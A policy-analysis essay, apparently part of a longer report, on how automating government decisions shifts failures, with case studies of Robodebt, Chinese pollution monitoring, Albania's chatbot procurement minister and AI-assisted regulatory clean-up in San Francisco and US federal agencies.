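The best evidence for this view is that averaging continued after people returned to the process, since human reviewers offer little protection if they have to apply the same unlawful rule. From February 2017 the department required a manual step before anyone's income was averaged, and it later hired large numbers of temporary staff because the online system had failed. Yet in the three financial years from mid-2017, between 52% and 66% of debts still involved averaging. The online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people by late January 2017, whereas the government eventually refunded about 381,000 people. Roughly three-quarters or more of those refunded must therefore have received their debts under versions in which staff had a larger role.

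There is a case against automation even if the software made no mistake. The plan could hardly have promised such large savings without automation, and those savings gave Cabinet much of its reason to approve the plan so quickly. Officers used to ask employers for records, and automation removed them from the stage at which they could have prevented a false debt. In a large manual programme, some officers would probably have refused to treat an average as proof, or quietly asked for payslips. The software applied the rule to everyone, including people whom a sensible officer would have left alone. Resistance from officers can be a useful safeguard, as a later section on rewriting regulations discusses.

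The first argument better explains why the debts were false and why the government kept collecting them. But it does not explain why a practice that officers had used sparingly for years suddenly affected hundreds of thousands of people. Here the promise of automation may have mattered more than the software. The government expected automation to deliver savings that no manual programme could have offered, and it committed to them. Once those savings were in the budget, the department hired people to do the work that the software could not.

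### Rules for later systems

The two explanations imply different reforms. If officials were the problem, the government needs them to write honest Cabinet papers, and it needs to make sure departments cannot mislead the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission recommended both kinds of change, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission made no further recommendations in 2026 because the government had already implemented those changes.

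Progress on automation has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body with the power to audit these systems. The government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle in November 2023, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* shows that it committed only to considering these two. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that neither the framework nor the audit body existed. Independent MP Kate Chaney also called for stronger regulation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), on the day the anti-corruption findings appeared.

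Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt and criticised it in a 2018 article, doubts that such rules would be enough. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that recent and planned reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build harmful systems. A right of appeal would not have stopped Robodebt unless the department also had to apply a ruling against it in one case to all the others.

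Even that right may be weaker in some newer programmes. The New Daily reports that people who challenge certain automated assessments can win only another assessment, after which the same system decides again.

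## Self-interested officials in Albanian procurement and Chinese pollution data

When China automated its air-pollution monitors between 2012 and 2014, the pollution that cities reported jumped by about a third, because local officials could no longer write down lower figures. This is some of the best evidence that automation can restrain self-interested officials, although cities later seem to have regained some influence over the readings. Albania promised more in September 2025, when it appointed a chatbot as a minister to keep corruption out of public contracts. There is no good public evidence that the chatbot has decided any tenders, and prosecutors accuse the heads of the agency that built it of rigging tenders.

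### Automatic monitors in China

China's central government judges local officials partly on air quality, and for years it relied on the same officials for the data. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues, describes one of the rewards for good air quality, the status of national environmental model city. From 2003, a city could qualify only if at least 80% of the days in a year were "blue sky days", with a pollution index of 100 or lower. In 2007 the government raised the threshold to 85%.

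If cities report honestly, readings just above a cutoff should be about as common as readings just below it. If a city reports 30 days with an index of 96 to 100 and only five days of 101 to 105, somebody has probably lowered some of the figures. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) looked for such drops in daily data from 2001 to 2010 and found them in about half of the cities. The test misses cruder cheating, though, since a city that reports 200 as 150 creates no drop at 100.

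Before monitoring was automated, a city's environmental bureau collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them, so the bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Automated stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, and the public could see them every hour. The system raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent. Cities kept their existing equipment for measuring PM10, which is particulate matter up to 10 micrometres across, so new instruments can't explain a change in the PM10 figures.

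Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the exact date on which each city switched. They studied 654 stations in 123 cities with a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a known point. In simplified form, their equation was

P_it = β A_it + f(d_it) + γ W_it + a_i + m_t + u_it.

Here P_it is the PM10 concentration that station i reported on day t, A_it is 1 once the station is automated and 0 before, and β is the jump in reported PM10 at the switch to automation. The function f follows the trend over the days d before and after the switch, W is the weather, and a_i and m_t allow for differences between stations and between months. The term u_it is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

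They estimated β at about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the 99.5 that stations reported on average after automation. A city with typical air would therefore have reported about 65 before automation. Over the following year, readings stayed roughly 24% to 32% higher, compared with nearby stations in cities that had not yet switched. Monthly readings also became about 42% more variable, which fits with officials having earlier hidden the worst pollution.

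Real pollution does not seem to have risen when cities switched. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities showed a jump. Cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have picked a season when falling pollution would hide the change. Among cities that waited for the deadline, the jump in reported pollution was even larger, at 57 micrograms.

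The differences between pollutants fit officials' incentives too. PM10 determined the official index more than 90% of the time, so officials gained little by understating anything else. When cities automated monitoring, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the jump separately for 74 cities and found clear underreporting in 33. The underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, but had little connection with the share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption. Pressure to meet a target may therefore lead officials to falsify data even where few of them take bribes.

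The false data probably harmed residents. After automation, online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little. Some of the increase may reflect the publicity about pollution that accompanied the new monitors.

### How cities regained some influence

City bureaus still had to maintain the automated stations, so local officials had physical access to them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials who sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes took it out when the readings became too low, and put it back when pollution rose. Real-time reporting did not prevent this, because the system correctly transmitted measurements of air that officials had already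 filtered.

In 2016 the central government transferred the maintenance of nearly 1,500 monitoring stations from cities to six private companies. It chose each city's operator, paid the operating costs and spread each company's work over several provinces, so that operators would be less likely to form close ties with local officials. But cities could still hire the same companies for other work, such as extra monitoring in industrial zones.

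Fisman and colleagues compared each city's dealings with its own operator to its dealings with the other five companies, which had no control over that city's readings. They included only cities and companies that did some business together between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city gave its own operator a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five. The average chance before the reform was 12.5%. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations' pollution readings were 3.3% to 5% lower, while satellite estimates for the same places did not change significantly.

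The extra contracts appeared mainly in cities whose party secretary, the most powerful local official, was still young enough to hope for promotion. Party secretaries older than 57 have little chance of promotion, and Fisman and colleagues found no effect in their cities. After the contracts, reported pollution fell while the satellite estimates stayed the same. A company already working in a city can offer it a better price, which is an innocent explanation for the contracts, but it doesn't explain either of these patterns.

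Even so, the study's evidence of collusion is statistical and includes no direct observation of an operator changing a reading. Satellite estimates are imprecise, so a gap of a few per cent is weaker evidence of falsification than a jump of 35%.

False readings can also make real pollution worse if they let officials go easier on polluters. After a city hired its operator, penalties for air pollution fell for firms within 15 kilometres of a station, relative to firms 30 to 45 kilometres away. But in the simplest version of the analysis, most of this gap came from more penalties for the distant firms, which tend to be smaller and less polluting. Penalties near the stations fell only slightly, so cities seem to have redirected enforcement more than they reduced it.

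Fisman and colleagues estimate that among cities with high initial pollution, fine-particle pollution fell by about 0.56 micrograms less in those that hired their operators. An earlier study estimated the total benefit of real-time monitoring at 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, so collusion might have cancelled most or all of that benefit in these cities. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods and periods.

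Automation still looks like a large improvement in the accuracy of the data. Officials had understated PM10 by about a third, whereas the later collusion seems to have lowered readings by a few per cent. Nobody has measured how much tampering with water and gauze lowered them in between.

### Albania's chatbot minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, wants to use technology to clean up public procurement, the process by which a government chooses its suppliers. Koha quotes him as calling Albania "a country of cousins", where complete fairness is hard to achieve. The simplest argument for letting software evaluate tenders is that it has no relatives to favor.

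Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services. When Rama presented it as a minister that September, he promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption" (quoted in The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*). In a speech to parliament, Diella's avatar claimed to have no personal ambitions or interests, according to Charter97 (2026).

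Diella's documented work is much more modest. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that in February it was technically still a chatbot, and quotes an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. According to Charter97, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella in December 2025 with more efficient and impartial procurement decisions. Their assessment is hard to reconcile with later events. In August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, and in November Rama said that work on the new procurement system was ready to begin.

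The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and manages e-Albania and many of the state's other computer systems. In December 2025 its director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. Prosecutors say the group used violence and intimidation to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. They also accuse three businessmen of helping the group through false invoices and sham bids.

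IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises what the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, had found by August. The agency's director and deputy faced charges of violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and two owners of technology companies also faced charges. Authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and the courts may yet reject the allegations. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, so the allegations are not direct evidence of how Diella works.

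The case has since grown. Authorities arrested one of the group's alleged leaders in late August, and a former head of the state intelligence service with alleged links to him has been under house arrest, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* In October, AKSHI's former director was still under investigation and had to report to prosecutors twice a month.

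The procurement model that Rama presented in November 2026 is a plan for decision support, which is more cautious than his 2025 suggestion that software would replace officials' judgment. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, AI would analyse risks, draft documents and help to run tenders, but people would still make the decisions.

Under the plan, a central purchasing body would handle tenders for ministries. Companies would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding, because Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers. Rama also said that Diella would supervise how officials write technical specifications, set spending limits and evaluate bids. The start date is unclear. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives a target of autumn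 next year, but in the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* from October 2026, the minister promises a start within the autumn.

### Moving self-interest to those who design the system

An institution can serve private interests even if its software has none. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that automation "relocates discretion, and therefore the strategic behavior, upstream" to the people who design, develop or buy a system. Their example is Amazon, which used its past hiring decisions to train software for screening job applicants. People had disadvantaged women one application at a time, and the choice to train on their decisions built the same bias into the software.

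The Amazon case shows how old bias can survive automation, but nobody there seems to have profited from the choice. A tender is a clearer example of self-interest. Suppose software ranks bids by

S_i = w · 100 · (p_min / p_i) + (1 − w) · q_i,

where p_i is the price that company i asks, p_min is the lowest price anyone asks, q_i is a quality score out of 100, and w is the weight on price.

Company A asks for €800,000 and has a quality score of 70. Company B asks for €1 million and has a quality score of 85. If the weight on price, w, is 0.6, A wins by 88 points to 82. If w is 0.3, B wins by 83.5 to 79. An official who expects bids like these and wants B to win can choose the lower weight before the tender opens, or require experience that only B has. The software will then calculate every score correctly and pick B.

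Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that prosecutors suspect something similar at AKSHI, where tender criteria may have favoured particular companies. Diella could help by comparing each specification with those for similar purchases and flagging unusual requirements. But officials would still decide what counts as unusual and whether to act on a warning.

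Corrupt officials and companies can also distort the records that a risk model learns from. A tender with only one bidder is an obvious warning sign. In his November speech, Rama said that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. But if companies enter sham bids, as prosecutors allege, a rigged tender has several bidders and looks competitive. If threats make rivals withdraw their appeals, it also looks uncontested. A model fitted to such records could rate some of the most corrupt tenders as the safest.

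Moving discretion to an earlier stage can still reduce the harm it does. In China, each new way of manipulating pollution data was more trouble than the last. Officials once only had to report a lower number. After monitoring was automated, they had to tamper with equipment, which someone might see, and after 2016 they apparently had to pay for influence with contracts.

Albania's plan centralizes decisions that many ministries used to make separately, so a corrupt choice of weights or requirements in the central system could affect far more contracts. However, outsiders would have fewer offices to watch.

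Automation may leave corruption untouched if officials still control the stage at which people pay bribes. This may be why algorithmic audit selection did not reduce corruption in Senegal. Officials can also be self-interested without seeking money. Promotion was the apparent motive in Chinese cities, much as political ambition lay behind the savings target that drove Robodebt.

### Who could check

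Cofone and Strandburg's main remedy is to require disclosure of a system's error profile, which records how often the system makes each kind of mistake and how those mistakes are distributed across groups. Agencies and companies often keep a system secret, arguing that people would game it or competitors would copy it. Both concerns can be genuine, but they can also be excuses for hiding careless or self-serving design. An error profile reveals little that anyone could exploit. If the errors were lopsided, the agency would have to justify them or disclose more.

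In China, researchers could check the monitors against satellite measurements, which no city controlled. Since 2008, the US embassy in Beijing had also published hourly readings, which were typically higher than the official ones and added to public doubts about them. Fisman and colleagues also needed public records of government contracts to find out which cities had hired their operators. In 2024 the Chinese government limited public access to the last three years of contracts, so outsiders would now struggle to repeat the study.

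Procurement records can't be checked against satellite measurements, as pollution data can. If officials shape a tender to suit one company, the result may look the same on paper as an honest award, and nobody has an independent list of corrupt tenders to measure the software's mistakes against. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that agencies can approximate the right answers by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. In Albania, outside auditors could examine randomly chosen tenders, including some that the software had rated as safe. They could also look at suppliers' profits, since Tirana Times describes very high profits among companies that won AKSHI contracts.

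The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but an audit that only repeated the calculations would find nothing wrong in the example of the two companies. Auditors would also need to know who set the weights and requirements, when, and whether they already knew which companies would bid. AKSHI may well hold those records, because it manages the state's databases and IT systems. It answers to the prime minister, so auditors would need access that neither AKSHI nor the prime minister could block.

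So far, the most effective check on AKSHI seems to have been Albania's special anti-corruption prosecution unit, created in 2019. Rival bidders could be another, because they have a strong reason to notice a specification written for someone else, but only if they can complain safely. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened him with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

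## Language models that find and rewrite regulations in the United States

In 2025 a language model helped San Francisco's lawyers find 528 legal requirements to write reports, and a year later the city repealed about 140 of them. The software made the search easy, but people took more than a year to agree on what to repeal. Federal officials have wanted language models to do much more, including choosing regulations to repeal and drafting new ones, and have disclosed little about the results. The inertia here is in rules that stay in place, rather than in unfinished cases as at Peru's environmental agency.

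### Why obsolete rules pile up

A legal duty normally lasts until somebody repeals it, and usually nobody has the job of looking for duties that no longer serve a purpose. A legislator who demands a new report can show voters that she is holding an agency to account, but she gets little credit for abolishing an old one. In San Francisco, the number of required reports more than doubled between 2000 and 2025, while the city's workforce grew by about 10%, according to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025). A single federal report, on the Social Security Administration's printing operations, took 95 employees more than four months.

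Searching for old rules by hand is also slow. San Francisco's code and resolutions run to nearly 16 million words. In 1982 the US Justice Department began counting federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers had only a rough guess of 3,000. Keyword searches are faster but unreliable, because one law may require an official to "report" and another to "furnish a written account". The word "report" also appears in thousands of places that impose no duty.

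A better search would not help when everyone concerned already knows that a rule is obsolete. For example, the Federal Reserve must report to Congress every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins, although the government stopped making them for circulation in 2012. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, note that the Federal Reserve has recommended ending the report since then, without success.

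### How the San Francisco search worked

Stanford University's RegLab built a search system called STARA and used it with the San Francisco City Attorney's Office. Language models have difficulty interpreting laws in pieces because a clause often makes no sense without words elsewhere in the law. For example, the clause "(c) the number of complaints received" creates a reporting duty if its section begins "By 1 March each year, the director shall report to the Board", but a model given only the clause can't identify that duty.

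STARA first divides the code into passages of about 1,000 words and attaches the relevant headings, definitions and opening words to each. The user then describes what to look for, and a language model expands the description into a detailed checklist. A broad keyword filter picks out several thousand candidate passages. The model then uses the checklist to classify each candidate as relevant or not, and writes an explanation.

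The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy:

precision = relevant provisions found / all provisions flagged,

recall = relevant provisions found / all relevant provisions in the code.

Lawyers waste time on false hits when a search has low precision, and they miss obsolete duties when it has low recall. The table shows the results of three test searches.

| Search | Provisions on earlier lists | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
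|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting duties | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

These figures are impressive but somewhat less certain than they look. The researchers estimated precision by checking 50 random results from each search, so the 94% for commissions is consistent with a true figure between about 84% and 98%. They measured recall against lists compiled by earlier researchers, which works only if the software and those researchers tended to miss different things. For example, suppose a code contains 900 duties in ordinary language and 100 in odd language. If an old list has only 600 of the ordinary ones and the software finds all 900, its measured recall is 100% even though it missed a tenth of the duties.

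The researchers also did not publish a separate accuracy test for the city's 528 reports. The closest substitute is the federal search for reporting duties, which had encouraging results.

The added context and detailed checklist mainly helped the model avoid false hits. Without them, it still found 99% of known federal crimes, but only 58% of what it flagged was relevant.

The researchers compared STARA with people searching for commissions. In about two hours, one city employee found 21 of 35 known commissions in a part of the code and another found 30. STARA searched the entire code and 15,833 resolutions in 20 minutes for $0.86 in computing costs, while the researchers estimated that a full human search would cost about $3,000. The comparison excludes the time people spend checking STARA's results and removing duplicates, but the saving would still be large. City Attorney David Chiu said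 the city would probably never have undertaken the project without the tool.

### What lawyers and legislators did with the list

The software only found the reporting duties. Lawyers then asked city departments which reports were obsolete, duplicated other work or no longer served a purpose. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) explains that the city could amend 488 of the 528 duties by ordinary legislation. The lawyers proposed deleting 140 of the 488, modifying 34 and leaving the other 64% unchanged. One proposed deletion was a report due every two years on newspaper racks, all of which the city had removed.

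The ordinance took much longer than the search. It was introduced on 2 June 2025 and reached a committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, a year later (Hanna 2026, *Legislative Update*). The full board passed it 7 to 4 in July 2026, and it took effect on 23 August.

By then the ordinance was 362 pages long, and several supervisors complained that they could not make sense of all the changes. One of them, Myrna Melgar, told colleagues she had used the AI model Claude to understand it (Mission Local, 2026). The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, said nobody could accurately review and summarise such a dense proposal in the two days available (San Francisco Public Press). She planned to send future bills like it back to the City Attorney to split into smaller ones.

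These objections led the board's president to postpone the vote for two weeks, and amendments then restored several reports, including those on sexual harassment complaints and help for small businesses. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' draft *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that supervisors also had to remove a change to equal pay reports, because another ordinance had abolished the duty to produce them while the bill was pending.

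Along with removing obsolete rules, the ordinance reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, which Supervisor Jackie Fielder opposed on civil liberties grounds. Less frequent audits may be reasonable, but that is a policy choice, and legislators had to accept or reject it in the same vote as the provisions on newspaper racks.

The consultation also had a weakness, because it gave departments more say than the people who read their reports. Departments know best which reports have become pointless, but they have an interest in less paperwork and less scrutiny. Supervisor Shamann Walton complained that everyone except the public had had a chance to comment. There is no evidence that departments abused the process, but a principal-agent problem could easily arise if a city asked only the departments that write reports which ones to keep.

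### Federal plans to repeal and draft rules

In the summer of 2025 the Washington Post obtained a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE expected to save 93% of the working hours involved. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment, or less than 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

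The White House was noncommittal about the plan, and the expected large number of repeals had not appeared by that autumn. DOGE's former general counsel has also disputed that software would do nearly everything, writing that agencies would still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

The Department of Transportation reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules in minutes or seconds. Tech Policy Press, citing a ProPublica investigation, reports that some staff feared their job would become proofreading, and that a supporter of the plan dismissed detailed justifications for rules as "word salad". AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) reports that the department had lost about 4,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. That left fewer people to catch mistakes. Some officials saw the plan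 largely as marketing.

Agencies have been more open about using AI to sort comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by category and sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency says people still supervise its use of AI on comments. According to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Treasury officials have reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents.

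Sorting comments by machine is a modest change from earlier practice. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, the law professor Cary Coglianese recalls contractors who photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by hand. He says software now does the sorting quickly and rather effectively.

But whether comments support or oppose a rule is a poor proxy for what an agency needs from them. Marcum and Paine, who both handled comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law requires agencies to consider the substance of comments, not their number. If 50,000 people send the same letter and one engineer explains that a required valve will fail in cold weather, the engineer's comment matters most. A tool that classifies 99.99% of these comments correctly could still miss the engineer's.

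Ascher suggests testing such tools on past rules whose comments staff have already read, or checking whether a tool's summary includes important comments that staff found on their own. The second test resembles the measurement of recall in San Francisco. He also argues that an agency should not use a language model when checking its answer takes as much work as doing the task without it.

### What courts require, and what outsiders can see

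A federal agency must give reasons both when it makes a rule and when it repeals one. Courts can overturn a decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The Supreme Court set out these grounds in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about the repeal of a car safety rule.

Ascher and Lewis argue that older rulings on computer models and staff work should also apply to AI. Courts have required agencies to explain a model's assumptions and methods and to defend them if challenged. A federal appeals court has also warned that an agency relying on badly skewed staff summaries may breach its duty to consider comments. An agency that approved an AI-written repeal after 12 minutes might struggle to meet these standards. But the rulings predate language models, and it is unclear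 how much human work courts will require.

Challengers first have to find out that an agency used AI. As of September 2026, agencies did not acknowledge using it in specific rules, and AI-written text can go unnoticed, according to law professor Bridget Dooling's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Courts also generally presume that officials acted properly, which makes it harder for challengers to demand details.

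This secrecy makes it hard to say how many errors the federal tools have made. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which student advocates allege that the Education Department used AI to review and answer public comments. Another lawsuit revealed that DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT whether individual humanities grants involved diversity programmes, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. Those decisions concerned grants, not regulations, but such short answers give a reviewer very little to check.

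More capable models will probably make fewer factual mistakes and write more persuasive justifications, but the rules may not improve. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. For example, an agency that has already decided to repeal a rule could use a good model to find the most defensible excuse.

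### A search and a quota

San Francisco listed all its reporting duties before deciding which to remove, whereas DOGE's plan fixed the share of rules to repeal before anyone had reviewed them, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme began with a savings target. A similar quota of one half would have forced San Francisco to delete 244 of its 488 amendable duties, 104 more than its lawyers proposed. The number of repealed rules is a proxy for relief from pointless burdens, and under a quota, an agency gets the same credit for repealing a valuable rule as for repealing a useless one.

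The city also had more people checking the results. Departments reviewed the list, lawyers drafted the changes, and legislators corrected the bill in public. Under DOGE's plan, a reviewer would have had 12 minutes to do much of this work.

Officials could also object more easily in San Francisco. The clerk and the supervisors knew that software had helped produce the bill, and they could delay or amend it before it became law. The federal process gives the public a formal right to comment, which San Francisco's critics felt they lacked in practice. But that right is less useful if software misreads the comments, and lawsuits usually come only after the rule is final.

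### When delay is a safeguard

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, December 2025) that liberal government depends on friction like the clerk's complaint. A supporter of automation might see that complaint as inertia that software should remove.

Livermore argues that even an elected government should meet resistance from its own institutions, because it may be hasty, mistaken or tyrannical. This differs from the usual account of the principal-agent problem, in which a good official faithfully does what the principal wants. Officials who object, demand reasons or delay an order they think wrong give others time to stop it. Software carries out the order, so if it replaces enough officials, a few people at the top can use the power of the state without persuading anyone below them.

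Livermore does not think a human reviewer solves this problem, because isolated workers who click "approve" all day have little opportunity to argue with each other or their superiors. He would accept "algocracy", in which algorithms support institutions where people still argue, but not "algoarchy", in which people no longer have places to resist. He concedes that it may be reasonable to rely more on algorithms in Albania's corrupt procurement system, although even there officials' discretion can help communities outside the ruling coalition gain some influence.

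San Francisco's experience offers some support for his view. Because the bill was delayed by two weeks, several useful reports were restored and mistakes were removed. The reports also create friction, since an annual audit forces a department to explain how it uses surveillance cameras.

The main objection is that friction protects bad rules as well as good ones. Suppose an old licensing rule keeps new companies out of a trade. The existing companies know exactly what they would lose from repeal and can pay lawyers to fight it, while the people who might start a business after repeal don't know yet that they would benefit. Officials who delay the repeal help the existing companies, whether or not they mean to. Nobody elected those officials, and voters who wanted the change may reasonably feel cheated.

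Resistance by officials is also an unreliable defence against abuse. Staff warned for years that Robodebt's debts were false, but their superiors ignored them, and other officials kept the scheme going through delay and concealment. An objection's effect seems to depend on whether it reaches somebody with the power and duty to answer it. Unlike an official who quietly leaves a file unprocessed, the clerk in San Francisco objected openly, gave reasons anyone could assess, and left the decision to elected supervisors.

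### Telling useful friction from waste

The value of a delay depends on how many bad changes it stops and how much it costs to postpone good ones. A rough formula is

V = h · s · L − g · b · t,

where h is the number of harmful changes in a package, s is the share of them that the delay catches, and L is the loss from each. The number of good changes is g, the yearly benefit of each is b, and t is the length of the delay in years.

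As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of San Francisco's 174 proposed changes were harmful, each would have cost the city $200,000, and a two-week delay caught six of them. The delay would have prevented $1.2 million in losses. If each of the other 164 changes saved $10,000 a year, the delay would have cost only about $63,000. A year's delay would have cost $1.64 million, so it would have been worthwhile only if it caught more of the harmful changes. This is why a short delay for serious review can be more valuable than a long wait in a queue.

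To estimate the actual numbers, a government could record what changed during each delay and who asked for the change. If long delays almost never alter a decision, they are probably waste, but if they mostly produce exemptions for well-connected companies, they are protecting vested interests. Independent reviewers could later examine a random sample of changes that went through and changes that officials stopped, and judge how many were harmful without knowing which were which.

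A city could also test whether the reports are useful by suspending a random half of those that departments consider useless and counting how many residents, journalists or legislators ask for them over the next year. If nobody asked, that would be good evidence against a report on newspaper racks but weaker evidence against a surveillance audit, because officials may follow the rules more carefully when they expect an audit, even if nobody reads it.

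## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The clearest successes were property valuation in Dakar, virus testing at the Greek border and pollution monitoring in China. In each case, someone could measure the right answer independently. That can't fully explain why they succeeded, because the US tax agency and Australia's welfare department could also have obtained good measurements, and their systems did serious harm.

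The table splits three of the eight cases into parts because the parts had different outcomes. The last column gives a rating of the evidence on whether the system removed the old failure.

| Case | Old failure | Cured? | New failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property values, Dakar | Noisy values that favoured the rich | Largely | Overvalued the cheapest homes | Strong: randomised, with independent valuations |
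| Tax audits, Senegal | Possible favouritism and poor selection | No | Inspectors neglected cases they had not chosen | Good on direction, weak on size |
| Case assignment, Peru | Backlog | No | Complex cases went to less experienced analysts | Weak: randomised, but possibly chance |
| Child protection, US | Missed danger and noise | Probably | Scores partly predict the agency's own behaviour | Moderate: two randomised trials |
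| Pretrial release, US | Judges' errors and noise | Not in the main trial | Unequal overrides in Kentucky | Strong for one county |
| Virus tests, Greece | Slow adaptation | Yes | Unequal treatment by origin | Good, but from the designers |
| Tax audits, US | Wasted audits and wrongly paid credits | Partly | Racial gap, and much unpaid tax missed | Mostly simulations |
| Robodebt, Australia | Too few reviews of overpayments | No | False debts on a huge scale | Strong: public inquiry |
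| Pollution data, China | Officials' false figures | Largely | Tampering and probable collusion | Strong |
| Procurement, Albania | Corruption | Unknown | Control concentrated in one agency | Very weak |
| Old rules, San Francisco | Inertia | Partly | A bill too long to check | Moderate: one city |
| Old rules, US federal | Inertia | Not visibly | A quota for repeals | Weak: plans and press reports |

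Five conditions might separate the successes from the failures. A condition is not always necessary if a system succeeded without it, and not sufficient if a system failed despite meeting it. Most of these judgments are debatable, and a dozen rows can only suggest explanations.

### Ground truth and the choice of target

Independent measurements clearly helped in Dakar, where assessors valued a sample of buildings, and in Greece, where laboratories returned results within two days. But Colorado's child protection score also seems to have reduced injuries, although its designers had no outside record of harm and fitted it to past removals of children from home. The US tax agency (IRS) had random audits to learn from, yet it looked mainly for wrongly claimed credits among low-income workers. The Australian department could have asked employers for pay records but chose to average annual income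 instead.

Ground truth therefore helps only if an agency uses it. The pattern may also be partly due to how researchers work. Without an independent measurement, they can rarely show that a system succeeded, so the table may leave out successes that nobody could prove.

A target that matches the goal seems more important. Greece's target was infections, and Dakar's formula estimated the rent that the law taxes. The match was weaker for Senegal's audit score, which targeted irregularities when the administration also wanted money, and for the federal plan, which counted repealed rules. But a good target was not enough for the pretrial score in Dane County, Wisconsin, which predicted the things a judge may consider. Nor was it enough for Peru's program, which had the same goal as its agency, finishing cases on time, but relied on unrealistic processing times.

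Colorado is again the exception among the successes, since its target, removal from home, is only a proxy for danger. It probably succeeded anyway because workers did not have to follow the score. When software replaces the official, no one is there to notice that the target is wrong in a particular case, so a poor target is a stronger objection to replacement than to decision support.

### What officials know and what people can contest

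Replacing officials should do less harm the less soft information they hold. Dakar's temporary valuers and Greece's border staff fit this pattern, as do Senegal's experienced tax inspectors, who chose better cases than the score did. Robodebt does not fit, because removing its officers did great damage even though they had no special knowledge of what someone earned each fortnight. The recipients had that knowledge, but the scheme made it hard for them to use it.

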